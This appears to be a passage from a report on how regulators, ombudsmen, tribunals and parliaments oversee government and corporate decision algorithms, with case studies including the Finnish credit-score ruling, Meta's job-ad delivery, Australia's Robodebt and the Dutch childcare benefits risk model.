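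The Dutch data protection authority has coordinated the country's algorithm supervision since January 2023. It gathers information about risks, works with regulators for fields such as finance, and publishes regular reports. In its annual report for 2023, it warned that government agencies were still widely using "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminate, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). Under the 2026 draft law, it would share the coordinating role with the inspectorate for digital infrastructure.

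The Dutch government budgeted €1 million for the coordination work in 2023, rising to €3.6 million by 2026. If the authority spent the full €3.6 million on examining the 433 systems, it would have about €8,300 for each, enough for roughly 40 hours of an expert's time at €200 an hour. The actual amount per system is lower because the budget must also cover coordination and reporting, and the 433 do not include the systems that cities use.

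Article 70 requires every country to give its authorities enough money, equipment and permanent staff. The staff must understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks in depth. A country that appoints ten authorities must find people with this mix of skills for each one or arrange for the authorities to share them. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate, but Article 70 does not require them to publish the reports, so outsiders can't easily compare supervisors across countries.

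EU-level enforcement is also short of staff. Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk (2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). National authorities can consult a panel of scientific experts, though they may have to pay.

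### Where supervision breaks down

With so many bodies involved, each can assume that another will act. In 2021, Rotterdam's audit office warned that the city's welfare fraud score might take gender and neighbourhood into account. A member of parliament then asked about local governments' use of algorithms. According to Compact, the interior minister decided against a national investigation, partly because municipalities were responsible for investigating their own algorithms.

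Two authorities can examine the same program and reach different conclusions. If a data protection authority approves a provider's fraud-detection program in March and a market surveillance authority bans it in June, the provider can reasonably complain. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), authorities should avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretations.

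Inspectors also depend heavily on the company they are inspecting. The provider writes the documentation, monitors the program after the sale and decides whether an event was serious enough to report. Such information can be unreliable. The Austrian credit agency, for example, denied holding scores it had already sent to other companies. Inspectors can guard against this by running the program on their own files, for which they already know the right answer. This works for questions such as whether a receipt is genuine. To test predictions of fraud, however, they need past cases that somebody investigated thoroughly, and the office may have investigated only the people the program flagged.

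The hardest problem is that governments supervise themselves. Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires all market surveillance authorities to act independently and impartially. For AI systems used by the police, border control or the courts, Article 74 also requires the supervisor to be a data protection authority or a body with equivalent guarantees of independence. That stricter rule does not cover welfare, so a government could appoint a minister to supervise a benefits program that another minister depends on to cut spending.

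Fines are also less of a threat to a public office than to a company. The AI Act lets each country decide how far its authorities may fine public bodies. Such a fine usually moves money from one part of the state to another, as when the Dutch data protection authority fined the Tax Administration after the childcare benefits scandal. The head of a benefits office probably worries more about an order to suspend a program, because claims would start to pile up.

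### Whether to build on data protection authorities

Mijatović doubted both the mandate and the expertise of data protection authorities. Her objection about the mandate is strongest for systems that use no personal data. For example, the Dutch AERIUS software can determine whether a farmer gets a permit, but data protection law barely covers its assumptions about nitrogen pollution.

Her objection is much weaker for a fraud program, which can hardly score applicants without using their personal data. In the DUO case, the Dutch authority was able to address discrimination as well as privacy because the GDPR requires organisations to use personal data lawfully and fairly. Data protection authorities can already enter an organisation's offices, demand all the personal data they need and order the organisation to stop using that data. EU law also guarantees their independence from the government.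 A new agency would need years to match this, and until December 2027 the AI Act would give it little to enforce against a benefits office.

Their expertise is more doubtful. Lawyers who are good at judging whether an office had permission to use someone's address may not know how to test 500 decision trees for bias. The authorities also have other work, and some complaints about credit scores have been waiting for years. An authority given a new duty but no new engineers would probably spend most of its time checking paperwork, because it already knows how to do that.

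For decisions about individuals, it seems sensible to give the data protection authority the lead, fund a technical team that other regulators can also use, and let the equality body start a joint test. The Dutch draft law comes fairly close to this, although two authorities would share the lead. Countries that prefer a new agency could give it the same guarantees of independence that the AI Act requires for supervisors of police systems.

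## Ombudsmen, equality bodies and tribunals

Someone who loses her housing benefit is unlikely to sue, and she may never have heard of a market surveillance authority. She can more easily complain to an ombudsman or appeal to a tribunal, often for free and without a lawyer. These quasi-judicial bodies hear from many people who would never go to court, so they may be the first outsiders to learn that a program is making mistakes.

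Equality bodies do similar work to ombudsmen, but they handle complaints of discrimination, including by private companies. A tribunal decides disputes much as a court does, but with simpler procedures. A national human rights institution is an independent public body that a state sets up to promote and protect human rights in general. One body can do several of these jobs. Powers vary by country, but the typical differences are as follows:

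| Body | Who can start a case | Cost to the person affected | How it gets the facts | Force of its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Somebody with a legal claim | Fees, lawyers and often the risk of paying the other side's costs | Mostly from what the parties submit | Binding |
| Tribunal | The person affected | Little or nothing | From the parties and its own questions | Usually binding in that case |
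| Ombudsman or equality body | The person affected, or often the body itself | Nothing | By demanding documents and sometimes inspecting offices | Usually a recommendation |
| National human rights institution | Often the institution itself | Nothing | By research and inquiries | Usually advice |

Many tribunals can also make a new decision themselves instead of sending the case back to the office that made the original one. For example, a tribunal member who has seen an applicant's rent receipts can grant the benefit without finding out why the program gave the applicant a score of 0.83.

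An ombudsman is better placed to question a whole system. Finland's Parliamentary Ombudsman, for instance, challenged the legal basis of automated tax decisions.

### A refused loan in Finland

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it did not have to give a reason, then said it had relied on a statistical credit score. He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, an equality body, which investigated for more than a year.

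Neither the lender, Svea Ekonomi, nor the national credit register had any record of the man missing a payment, and Svea Ekonomi had not asked about his income. His score therefore depended on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. The system awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish.

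When attempts to settle the case failed, the Ombudsman took it to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. Once the facts suggest discrimination, Finnish law shifts the burden of proof to the company, as in the Deliveroo case. *The Report of the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman to the Parliament* (2018) explains that the company can meet that burden by showing, for example, that it had an acceptable aim and used proportionate means.

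The comparisons with a woman and with a Swedish speaker were strong evidence because each changed only one characteristic. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, cited economic reasons, according to a statement by the Ombudsman published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The lender's country manager told the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset that every credit decision was an overall assessment and that many other lenders used similar scoring. But the tribunal found that the lender had not assessed the man individually and had relied mainly on characteristics protected by law. It called this multiple discrimination.

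The tribunal also said that nobody can deduce a person's ability to repay from where they live, even with statistics. This is doubtful, since default rates may well differ between places, but the ruling did not depend on it. According to a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2020), the tribunal considered using gender prohibited without exception and using native language particularly reprehensible. Using age might be acceptable, mainly for young people. A lender could therefore break the law even if its score was accurate.

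The tribunal issued decision 216/2017 on 21 March 2018, according to EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, which Svea Ekonomi would have to pay only if it disobeyed. The company had six months to comply. It announced an appeal but never filed one.

This order helped other borrowers more than most individual court cases do, because it covered the lender's method as well as the man's score. The data protection authority later ordered the company to explain its scoring logic to a person who had complained, and in 2020 FIN-FSA reminded every bank offering consumer credit in Finland to take the tribunal's interpretation into account. The man had waited two years and eight months for a ruling about an online purchase. The tribunal could not award him compensation, and suing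 for it would have exposed him to legal costs.

### Job advertisements on Facebook

Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta* describes a 2023 petition to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which is both the country's national human rights institution and an equality body. Global Witness, a campaign group, and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch foundation, complained about the algorithm that decides which Facebook users see a job advertisement. The workings of that algorithm are not public, whereas the Finnish tribunal knew which four facts the score used.

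Global Witness had tested the algorithm by buying advertisements for real jobs in several countries in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, 90.9% of the advertisements for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, went to men, and 78.6% of those for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, went to women. Chance can't explain a gap this large. If an algorithm showed an advertisement to 100 people chosen at random from an audience that was half male, about 50 would be men, and more than 65 would be very unusual.

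Advertisers were not an obvious explanation either, since Meta does not allow them to target job advertisements by gender. The algorithm learns from what users click, so it may have learned that men click on mechanics' jobs more often. A woman can't click on a vacancy she never sees, so the algorithm gets little evidence that some women want to be mechanics, and it then shows the job to even fewer women. The advertisements people see therefore may not simply reflect what interests them.

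On 18 February 2025 the Institute ruled that the tests were enough to presume indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group. Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs but did not disprove that this could reinforce stereotypes. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* reports the Institute's finding that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take steps against it. Meta had not shown that it did so.

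Organisations made the complaint, which was important because a woman does not know which vacancies Facebook did not show her. In Finland at the time, the Ombudsman needed an injured party's consent to take a case to the tribunal. A rule like that protects people from becoming test cases against their will, but it makes hidden discrimination very hard to challenge.

The Institute cannot fine Meta, and its decision is not binding. The French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion that October and recommended changes. Meta rejected the ruling within a month, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Such recommendations depend on publicity and on the chance that somebody will take the same evidence to court. A binding order would be stronger only if it carried a suitable penalty, since the €100,000 that persuaded a Finnish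 lender is less than Meta earns in a minute.

### Judging a model by its results

Both bodies compared how the system treated different people and then required the company to justify the difference. They did not have to find out how the model turned its inputs into an output. An equality body could do the same with a benefits office. Suppose a fraud program flags 12% of single mothers but only 5% of other applicants with similar rent records. The office would have to justify the gap, and it would lose if it answered that no one can follow the model.

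The office might have a good answer, such as that single mothers' incomes changed more often, so their files contained more errors. The equality body would then have to judge whether the office had checked this properly and whether a less harmful method would have worked as well. It may need a statistician for that, but it still would not have to follow the model's calculations.

This approach only works for discrimination. If a filing error made the program refuse one applicant, there may be no difference between groups to find, and she needs a tribunal that will look at her rent receipts.

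A company that suspects its own algorithm of discriminating can also ask for a ruling, as the Dutch dating app Breeze did. Breeze had access to its own data, which outsiders usually lack. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Breeze was right to suspect its matching algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users and had to prevent this. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) analyses the decision.

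Global Witness could test Facebook because anyone can buy an advertisement, but nobody can lawfully file a thousand invented benefit claims, so an equality body needs the benefits office's records. France's family benefits agency was still defending the secrecy of its scoring program's source code in January 2026, according to a brief by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that is challenging the program in court. The French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, has made submissions in the same case. The ombudsman would learn less from the source code than from a table of who was flagged and who turned out to owe money, but an agency that keeps the code secret may not volunteer the table either.

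The Finnish Ombudsman can inspect premises and demand a report of events under threat of a fine. By the end of 2017, after three years with these powers, she had carried out one inspection. An office with too few staff can make only limited use of its legal right of access.

Public registers of algorithms help to some extent. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, worked with eight people, including municipal ombudsmen, campaigners and city staff, to map a program that Dutch caseworkers use to assess welfare claims. The program applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. The register listed its datasets, its legal basis and the role of caseworkers. But the participants identified hazards that they could not have seen from the register alone, including wrongful refusals that people had no way to contest and a gradual decline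 in the program's performance. Eight people and one program are a small basis for general conclusions, but the result supports earlier critics' suggestion that cities write registers for ombudsmen and other watchdogs, who can use technical detail that most citizens can't.

### National human rights institutions

Ombudsmen and tribunals mostly act after something has gone wrong, but a human rights institution can advise an office before it buys a system. The Danish Institute for Human Rights published guidance in 2020 on assessing the human rights effects of digital projects. In 2023 the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights noted that a growing number of businesses and some public bodies were using it. The European network of human rights institutions set up a working group on AI in 2022 and, like Equinet, took part as an observer in drafting the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

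Their broad mandate is useful because fixing one problem can create another. A participant in the Commissioner's 2023 consultation warned that reducing the risk of discrimination by gender may increase it for disability or ethnicity. For instance, a benefits program might stop counting part-time work against people, which had mostly harmed women, and start relying more on gaps in employment, which are common among people with long illnesses. An equality body investigating only a complaint about gender might miss the new harm.

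But advice has little effect on an office that does not want it. Institutions that can also investigate complaints, as the Dutch one does, or join court cases are better placed to get an answer.

### Robodebt

Oversight failed badly in Australia's Robodebt scheme, even though the calculation was simple enough to do by hand. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services compared benefit payments with income records from the tax office. If the two did not seem to match, the department asked the person to explain. If it did not get evidence it accepted, it spread the income evenly over the period in the tax record, often a whole year, and demanded money back.

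Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, $26,000 in total. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the rest of the year. She earned nothing while on benefit, so she owes nothing. Averaging her earnings over the year assigns her $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 on benefit.

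To see the effect, assume simplified rules under which she may earn $100 a fortnight without penalty and then loses 50 cents of benefit per extra dollar. Her benefit in a fortnight with earnings $y$ is

$$b(y) = \max\big(0,\; 550 - 0.5 \times \max(0,\, y - 100)\big)$$

At earnings of $1,000, $b$ is $100. The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and demand $5,850.

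Averaging could also create a false debt for somebody who was on benefit all year and reported every dollar correctly. A casual worker who earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13 is entitled to $7,150 under the same rules. Under averaging, she appears entitled to only $100 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total, which creates a debt of $4,550. This happens because a benefit cannot fall below zero. The last $800 she earns in a working fortnight does not affect her benefit, but averaging moves some of it into fortnights where it does. The method was accurate for people with the same earnings every fortnight, which probably made it look more reasonable than it was.

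#### Rulings that changed one debt at a time

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), whose first tier decided social security cases for free. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department had to prove that the person owed money, and could not instead make her find payslips from years earlier to prove that she did not. Making her do so put the burden of proof on her, whereas in the Finnish and Dutch discrimination cases it fell on the organisation that had the records.

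Carney ruled against Robodebt debts five times. He later testified that he lost his tribunal post after those rulings (The New Daily, 2024). The timing does not prove the rulings were the reason, but tribunal members who depend on the government for reappointment may well worry about losing their posts over such rulings.

The rulings cancelled the debts under review, but the scheme continued. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later official inquiry, which found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and kept averaging. First-tier decisions were not public, but an appeal would have taken the cases to the second tier and made the findings public. By not appealing, the government avoided publicity and the risk of a ruling that was harder to ignore. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran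 the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

A department that cares mainly about revenue has a strong incentive to behave like this. If it claims 100,000 debts of $2,000 each and one person in a hundred appeals and wins, it loses $2 million and can still collect up to $198 million from the rest. If the department itself appeals and loses in public, it may have to give up the full $200 million. A tribunal can therefore correct every case it hears and still leave almost all of the harm in place.

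An ombudsman should be able to fill this gap by investigating the scheme as a whole. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, investigated and in April 2017 published a report criticising the scheme's confusing letters and poor service. But the report did not settle whether the debts were lawful, and ministers cited it in the scheme's defence. A weak investigation can do more damage than none if the public takes it as approval. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned about averaging as early as 2014. According to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

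#### The Federal Court and the Royal Commission

Deanna Amato sued with help from Victoria Legal Aid after the department took her tax refund towards a debt of about $2,750. The department had earlier cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt after she went to court, so the judges never ruled on the method in her case. In Amato's case, the government conceded in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared that the demand for her debt was not valid because averaged income could not show that she owed it. Carney had relied on essentially the same flaw in his first ruling, more than two and a half years earlier.

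The court's order was public and binding, and the government could not treat the case as a dispute about one person. The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone and in 2020 promised refunds. The Federal Court judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* notes that the scheme was also linked to suicides.

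A Royal Commission, an official inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". As quoted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she was disheartened by how ineffective the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and the government's legal services office had been, because none of them had presented "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance".

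The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations about these failures:

- The tribunal's replacement should publish first-instance social security decisions that involve significant legal conclusions, and departments should bring such decisions to the attention of senior officials.
- Heads of departments should have a legal duty to make sure their staff help the Ombudsman, who should also get a stronger power to obtain information.
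- Offices that automate decisions should say so in plain language, offer a clear route to review and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts.
- The government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

Publishing tribunal decisions is probably the cheapest of these reforms and among the most useful. If Carney's reasoning had been public, any welfare lawyer could have copied it into the next appeal, and journalists could have counted the government's defeats. Privacy is a poor reason for secrecy, because names are easy to remove. The duty to help the Ombudsman is worth having, but an official willing to mislead an investigator may ignore it. The power to obtain documents directly is a better protection, because an investigator who had the 2014 legal advice would not have needed to rely on officials' accounts of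 it.

The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations from the commission and accepted all of them, fully or in principle. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the AAT, under a law that requires it to publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications.

Accountability for individuals took longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it, but later reversed that decision. In March 2026, NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four. One of the two was a manager who misled officials preparing a Cabinet submission about the scheme in 2015, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*.

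Progress on the law for automated decisions has been even slower. When the anti-corruption findings appeared, Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for legislation with mandatory transparency, safeguards and oversight. A limit on complexity like the one Mijatović proposed would not have stopped Robodebt, because any caseworker could do the scheme's calculation, which divided a year's income by 26. The people who received the debt letters needed a public ruling that the department had to apply to everybody.

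## Parliamentary authorisation and inquiry

A parliament can change the rule for everybody, whereas tribunal members cancelled Robodebt debts one at a time. It can decide by law which decisions offices may automate, require offices to report regularly on the systems they use, and investigate when something goes wrong. Finland's parliament passed a law on automated decisions after one of its ombudsmen objected to how the tax office worked.

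### Finland's law on automated decisions

The Finnish parliament elects ombudsmen to check whether officials obey the law. In November 2019, Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman Maija Sakslin criticised the Tax Administration for deciding large numbers of cases by computer without a clear legal basis. Under the Finnish constitution, every use of public power must be based on an act of parliament, and officials are personally responsible for the lawfulness of their actions. If a computer issues a tax decision that nobody has approved, it is unclear which official a wronged taxpayer can hold responsible.

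Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had similar concerns. Finland has no constitutional court, so this committee of elected members checks bills against the constitution, with advice from law professors. In practice, governments follow its opinions. In 2019 it examined a bill that would have allowed automated decisions on immigration, and it called for a general law instead of separate rules for each field. The Ministry of Justice started work on such a law around the end of that year.

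The government sent its bill to parliament in September 2022, and the committee gave its opinion in January 2023 (Hirvonen 2023). Parliament approved the bill on 23 February, and the law entered into force on 1 May, according to Varma's *Automated decision-making*. Offices that already used automated procedures got another 18 months to comply, so the full rules did not apply to them until about five years after Sakslin's criticism. VATupdate reported that the government was preparing a separate proposal for tax and customs. The Tax Administration can now decide tax matters partly or completely by computer, according to YTJ's *Automated decision-making*.

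Under the general law, an office may automate a decision only if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the part that does. A person must also have written the decision rules in advance, based on the applicable law. A program could therefore calculate an applicant's housing benefit from her income, rent and household size. If it found a gap in her rent records, an official would have to judge her explanation.

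The requirement that a person write the rules stops machine learning from making the decision, because a computer works out the weights of a learned model. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, accordingly states that it does not use learning AI for automated decisions. The requirement also excludes models whose weights are frozen, so Finland avoids the dispute over them that followed the French and EU rulings. The rules must also follow from the applicable law, which prevents an official from getting round the requirement by copying a learned points table into the program by hand. A statute that sets limits on income and rent, for example, gives an office no grounds to refuse people for resembling past fraudsters.

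The law also requires offices to be open about automation. PRH, the patent and registration office, publishes a "deployment decision" that describes each automated procedure and its conditions. People can generally ask an official, free of charge, to reconsider an automated decision. To check quality, Finnish Customs has its staff handle some cases that it could automate, chosen partly at random. It does not automate penalties.

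The law's main weakness is that it covers only full automation. If PRH's software drafts a decision and an officer approves it, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. A benefits office could therefore use a learned model to draft refusals or choose whom to investigate, as long as an official formally made the decision. Rules written by people can also be unfair or unlawful, as Robodebt's averaging formula was.

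### Registers of algorithms

After authorising automation, a parliament still needs to know which systems offices use. In 2021 the Dutch House of Representatives adopted a motion asking the government for a register of its algorithms. In March 2022 it adopted the motion on mandatory human rights impact assessments that the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights later cited.

Neither motion created a legal duty. A minister may decline to carry out a motion but risks losing the House's confidence. According to de Troya and colleagues, the Dutch assessment form remains a tool for reflection within an organisation rather than a strict compliance test for outside auditors.

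The national register opened in December 2022. According to its website, it should help citizens, their advocates, the media and supervisors check what the government does. The city that de Troya and colleagues studied lists 18 systems in use and two that it has retired, ranging from one that monitors improper waste disposal to one that helps caseworkers assess welfare claims. Rotterdam's auditors found it unclear whom their city's register was supposed to inform. But a register that few citizens read may still be useful, because officials have to take stock of their systems and think about the risks to fill it in.

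The national audit of October 2024 found that nearly all of the central government's AI systems were missing from the register. The register has grown since, but the number of entries alone is not enough to work out how many systems are missing. To find out, someone outside the departments has to count the systems separately, as the auditors did.

British parliamentary committees have found similar gaps. In *Technology rules?* (2022), the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee counted more than 30 public bodies and programmes with some role in new technology for the justice system. It recommended a compulsory register of the algorithms that police and courts use, minimum standards, a national body to certify new tools, and training for the people who use them. The government rejected most of the main proposals.

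The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that departments had published only 33 records in the central register by January 2025, although government policy required them to take part. The committee can question officials in public and demand a reply from the government, but it cannot order a department to adopt its recommendations. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained in *Computer Weekly* that the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, was withholding key information about tools that its own assessments had found to be biased.

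Even a complete register can mislead members of parliament. An accurate entry for the risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would have recorded that the model selected applications for staff to check and that staff made every decision, but it would not have shown that parents were losing their homes.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what working or studying parents spend on registered childcare. The tax office's benefits department pays it in advance and works out the final amount later. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents on low incomes could have up to 96% of their costs covered, while those on high incomes got 33.3%.

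Suppose a low-income mother has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. She receives €11,520 in benefits and has to pay the remaining €480 herself, but pays only €400. If the office recalculated her benefit based on the €11,920 the childcare provider actually received, she would owe about €77. Instead, the office would set her benefit to zero and demand the whole €11,520 back. A high-income parent who made the same mistake would owe about €4,000, so this "all or nothing" approach hit the poorest families hardest.

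Many parents also could not get an affordable repayment plan. If the office suspected malice or gross negligence, it refused a personal plan and demanded the money in 24 equal instalments. The mother in the example would have to pay €480 a month. Amnesty International found that the office automatically assumed intent or gross negligence when parents owed more than €3,000 and it had labelled them fraudsters. The office seized cars and forced people to sell their homes. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

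*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, found that the benefits law did not require any of this. In 2009 the benefits department asked the state's lawyer whether it could set the benefit to zero when a parent had not paid their own share. The lawyer recommended judging each case on its merits and thought a partial benefit was possible, but called the strict option "arguable". The department chose the strict option and later applied it to administrative errors such as a missing signature.

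The law did make it harder to correct such a choice. In 2004 the advisory department of the Council of State recommended a hardship clause, which would have let the office depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused because it wanted the benefits department to work like a machine and thought exceptions would slow it down. Members of parliament considered adding the clause themselves but passed the law without it.

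Officials became even stricter in 2013, after the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch benefits. The department received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recoup the same amount every year by cutting incorrect payments. It also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare provider of fraud. Senior tax officials discussed an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, which meant accepting that innocent parents would suffer, but the committee found no data to support the percentages.

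### The risk-classification model

The tax office also used a self-learning model to decide which applications to check. According to the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022), it ran the model every month from April 2013 to November 2019 on new and changed applications for childcare and housing benefit. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described how the model worked in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020). The model compared each application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones and gave it a score between 0 and 1. In principle, staff checked every application scoring above 0.8 by hand, then the highest-scoring of the rest.

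One employee told the authority that staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The junior minister later reported that staff had checked about 79,000 different people between 2014 and 2019, or about 1,100 a month. If the employee meant 100 a month, that cannot have been the usual number.

A caseworker reviewed every application that the model selected and decided whether the applicant was entitled to the benefit, but could not see which facts had produced the high score. The office withheld payment during the review and usually asked the applicant for evidence. Until the end of 2019, caseworkers applied the rules strictly, so they could stop the benefit and demand repayment over a small unpaid contribution.

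The model was probably not too complex to explain, although Amnesty International calls it a black box and it was one for the caseworkers. Each version came with a scorecard, a table that assigned points to a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. The May 2018 scorecard had two lines for nationality, with scores nine points apart. The main obstacle was that the office did not show caseworkers which indicators had raised an applicant's score, even though it could have.

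The model's continued learning caused a different problem, because the office had not documented how it trained the versions before March 2016. The office told the data protection authority that the model had used nationality since 2013, but the authority could confirm this only for 2016 onwards.

The nationality indicator recorded whether an applicant was Dutch, and the model treated people with dual nationality as Dutch. Fraud investigators used dual nationality separately, and DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that the tax office admitted singling out some 11,000 families as dual nationals. The office removed the indicator from the model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. But another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, showed how long they had been in the country, so it was also linked to nationality.

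The model disproportionately selected people without Dutch nationality, single people and people on low incomes. A later parliamentary committee found that the office had never tested whether its indicators were valid and reliable. The committee's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), also warned of a feedback loop in which repeatedly checking the same groups reinforced the bias against them.

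Such a loop can arise even when two groups make mistakes at the same rate. Suppose 1,000 single mothers and 1,000 couples apply, and each group makes 100 mistakes. If staff check 500 of the single mothers and 100 of the couples at random, they will find about 50 mistakes among the single mothers and ten among the couples. A model that treated all unchecked applications as correct would predict five times as many mistakes among single mothers, and would select even more of them for checks.

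### How much harm the model did

The model's share of the harm is hard to quantify. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to discrimination or to the model. In April 2022 the government was still planning to compare the people the model had selected with those registered as victims. Many parents got into trouble because investigators suspected their childcare provider, and the model might have played no part in those cases. But the junior minister admitted in the same letter that staff had also added the model's scores to some fraud investigations, contrary to what the government had told parliament in December 2021.

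One way to separate the causes is to imagine removing them one at a time. Without the model, the tax office would have checked different people, and the mother who had underpaid by €80 could still have owed €11,520 if it had picked her. If the office had kept the model but reduced benefits proportionately, she would have faced a delay, a request for documents and a bill for €77. A delay can be serious for somebody with no savings, but families seldom lose their homes over one.

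Officials' strict practice therefore probably explains most of the severity of the harm, while the model probably explains part of its unequal distribution. The practice was possible because the law had no hardship clause. Banning the model would have ended one form of discrimination but would not have cancelled any debts.

### What the overseers did

Several independent bodies dealt with the scandal while it was going on, but most of them acted late or saw only part of it:

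| Date | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Council of State | Upheld repayment of the full benefit |
| August 2017 | National Ombudsman | Criticised the treatment of 232 families |
| October 2019 | Council of State | Rejected "all or nothing" |
| November 2019 | House of Representatives | Got the government to suspend forced collection in similar cases |
| July 2020 | Data protection authority | Found unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality |
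| December 2020 | House of Representatives | Published its first inquiry |
| November 2021 | Data protection authority | Fined the finance minister €2.75 million |
| April 2022 | Data protection authority | Imposed a further fine of €3.7 million |
| February 2024 | House of Representatives | Published its second inquiry |

The courts did the most to keep the "all or nothing" approach in place. The tax office deliberately sought rulings that would confirm it, and the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, provided them. Officials then told ministers that they had no choice under the law. In late 2012 the junior finance minister, Frans Weekers, wanted a group of parents to pay only the contributions they had missed. After a ruling that December, his officials advised him to reclaim everything, and he agreed.

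The National Ombudsman's 2017 report identified much of what was wrong. It found that the office had stopped payments to a whole group of parents without a proper basis and then taken far too long over their objections. But ministers and officials treated the case as isolated. That September, members of parliament asked whether parents had suffered unnecessarily, and Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, answered that there was no evidence of this. Three years later, Wiebes testified under oath that his answer had been "idiotic". An internal benefits department memo had argued for compensation in March 2017, but nobody had told him about it.

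The data protection authority was slow partly because the tax office misinformed it. The authority received a tip about the use of nationality in April 2017. In July the tax office wrote that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. It admitted that this was wrong in April 2019, when inspectors visited its premises. The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that the tax office had misled investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. Some evidence no longer existed because an employee had deleted searches of applicants by nationality, citing the GDPR.

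Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) imposed the first fine on 25 November 2021, based on these findings. The second was for a separate list of suspected fraudsters that the tax office had used for years. The two fines total €6.45 million, about a quarter of what the benefits department had to recoup each year through its extra checks.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) looked at effects instead of intentions. In 2022 it used a large amount of data to test whether the tax office had selected people of foreign origin more often than people of Dutch origin. It found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, so the tax office had to prove in each complaint that it had not discriminated. This helped parents who could not find out why the office had picked them, but for many the finding came years after they had lost their money.

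### The two parliamentary inquiries

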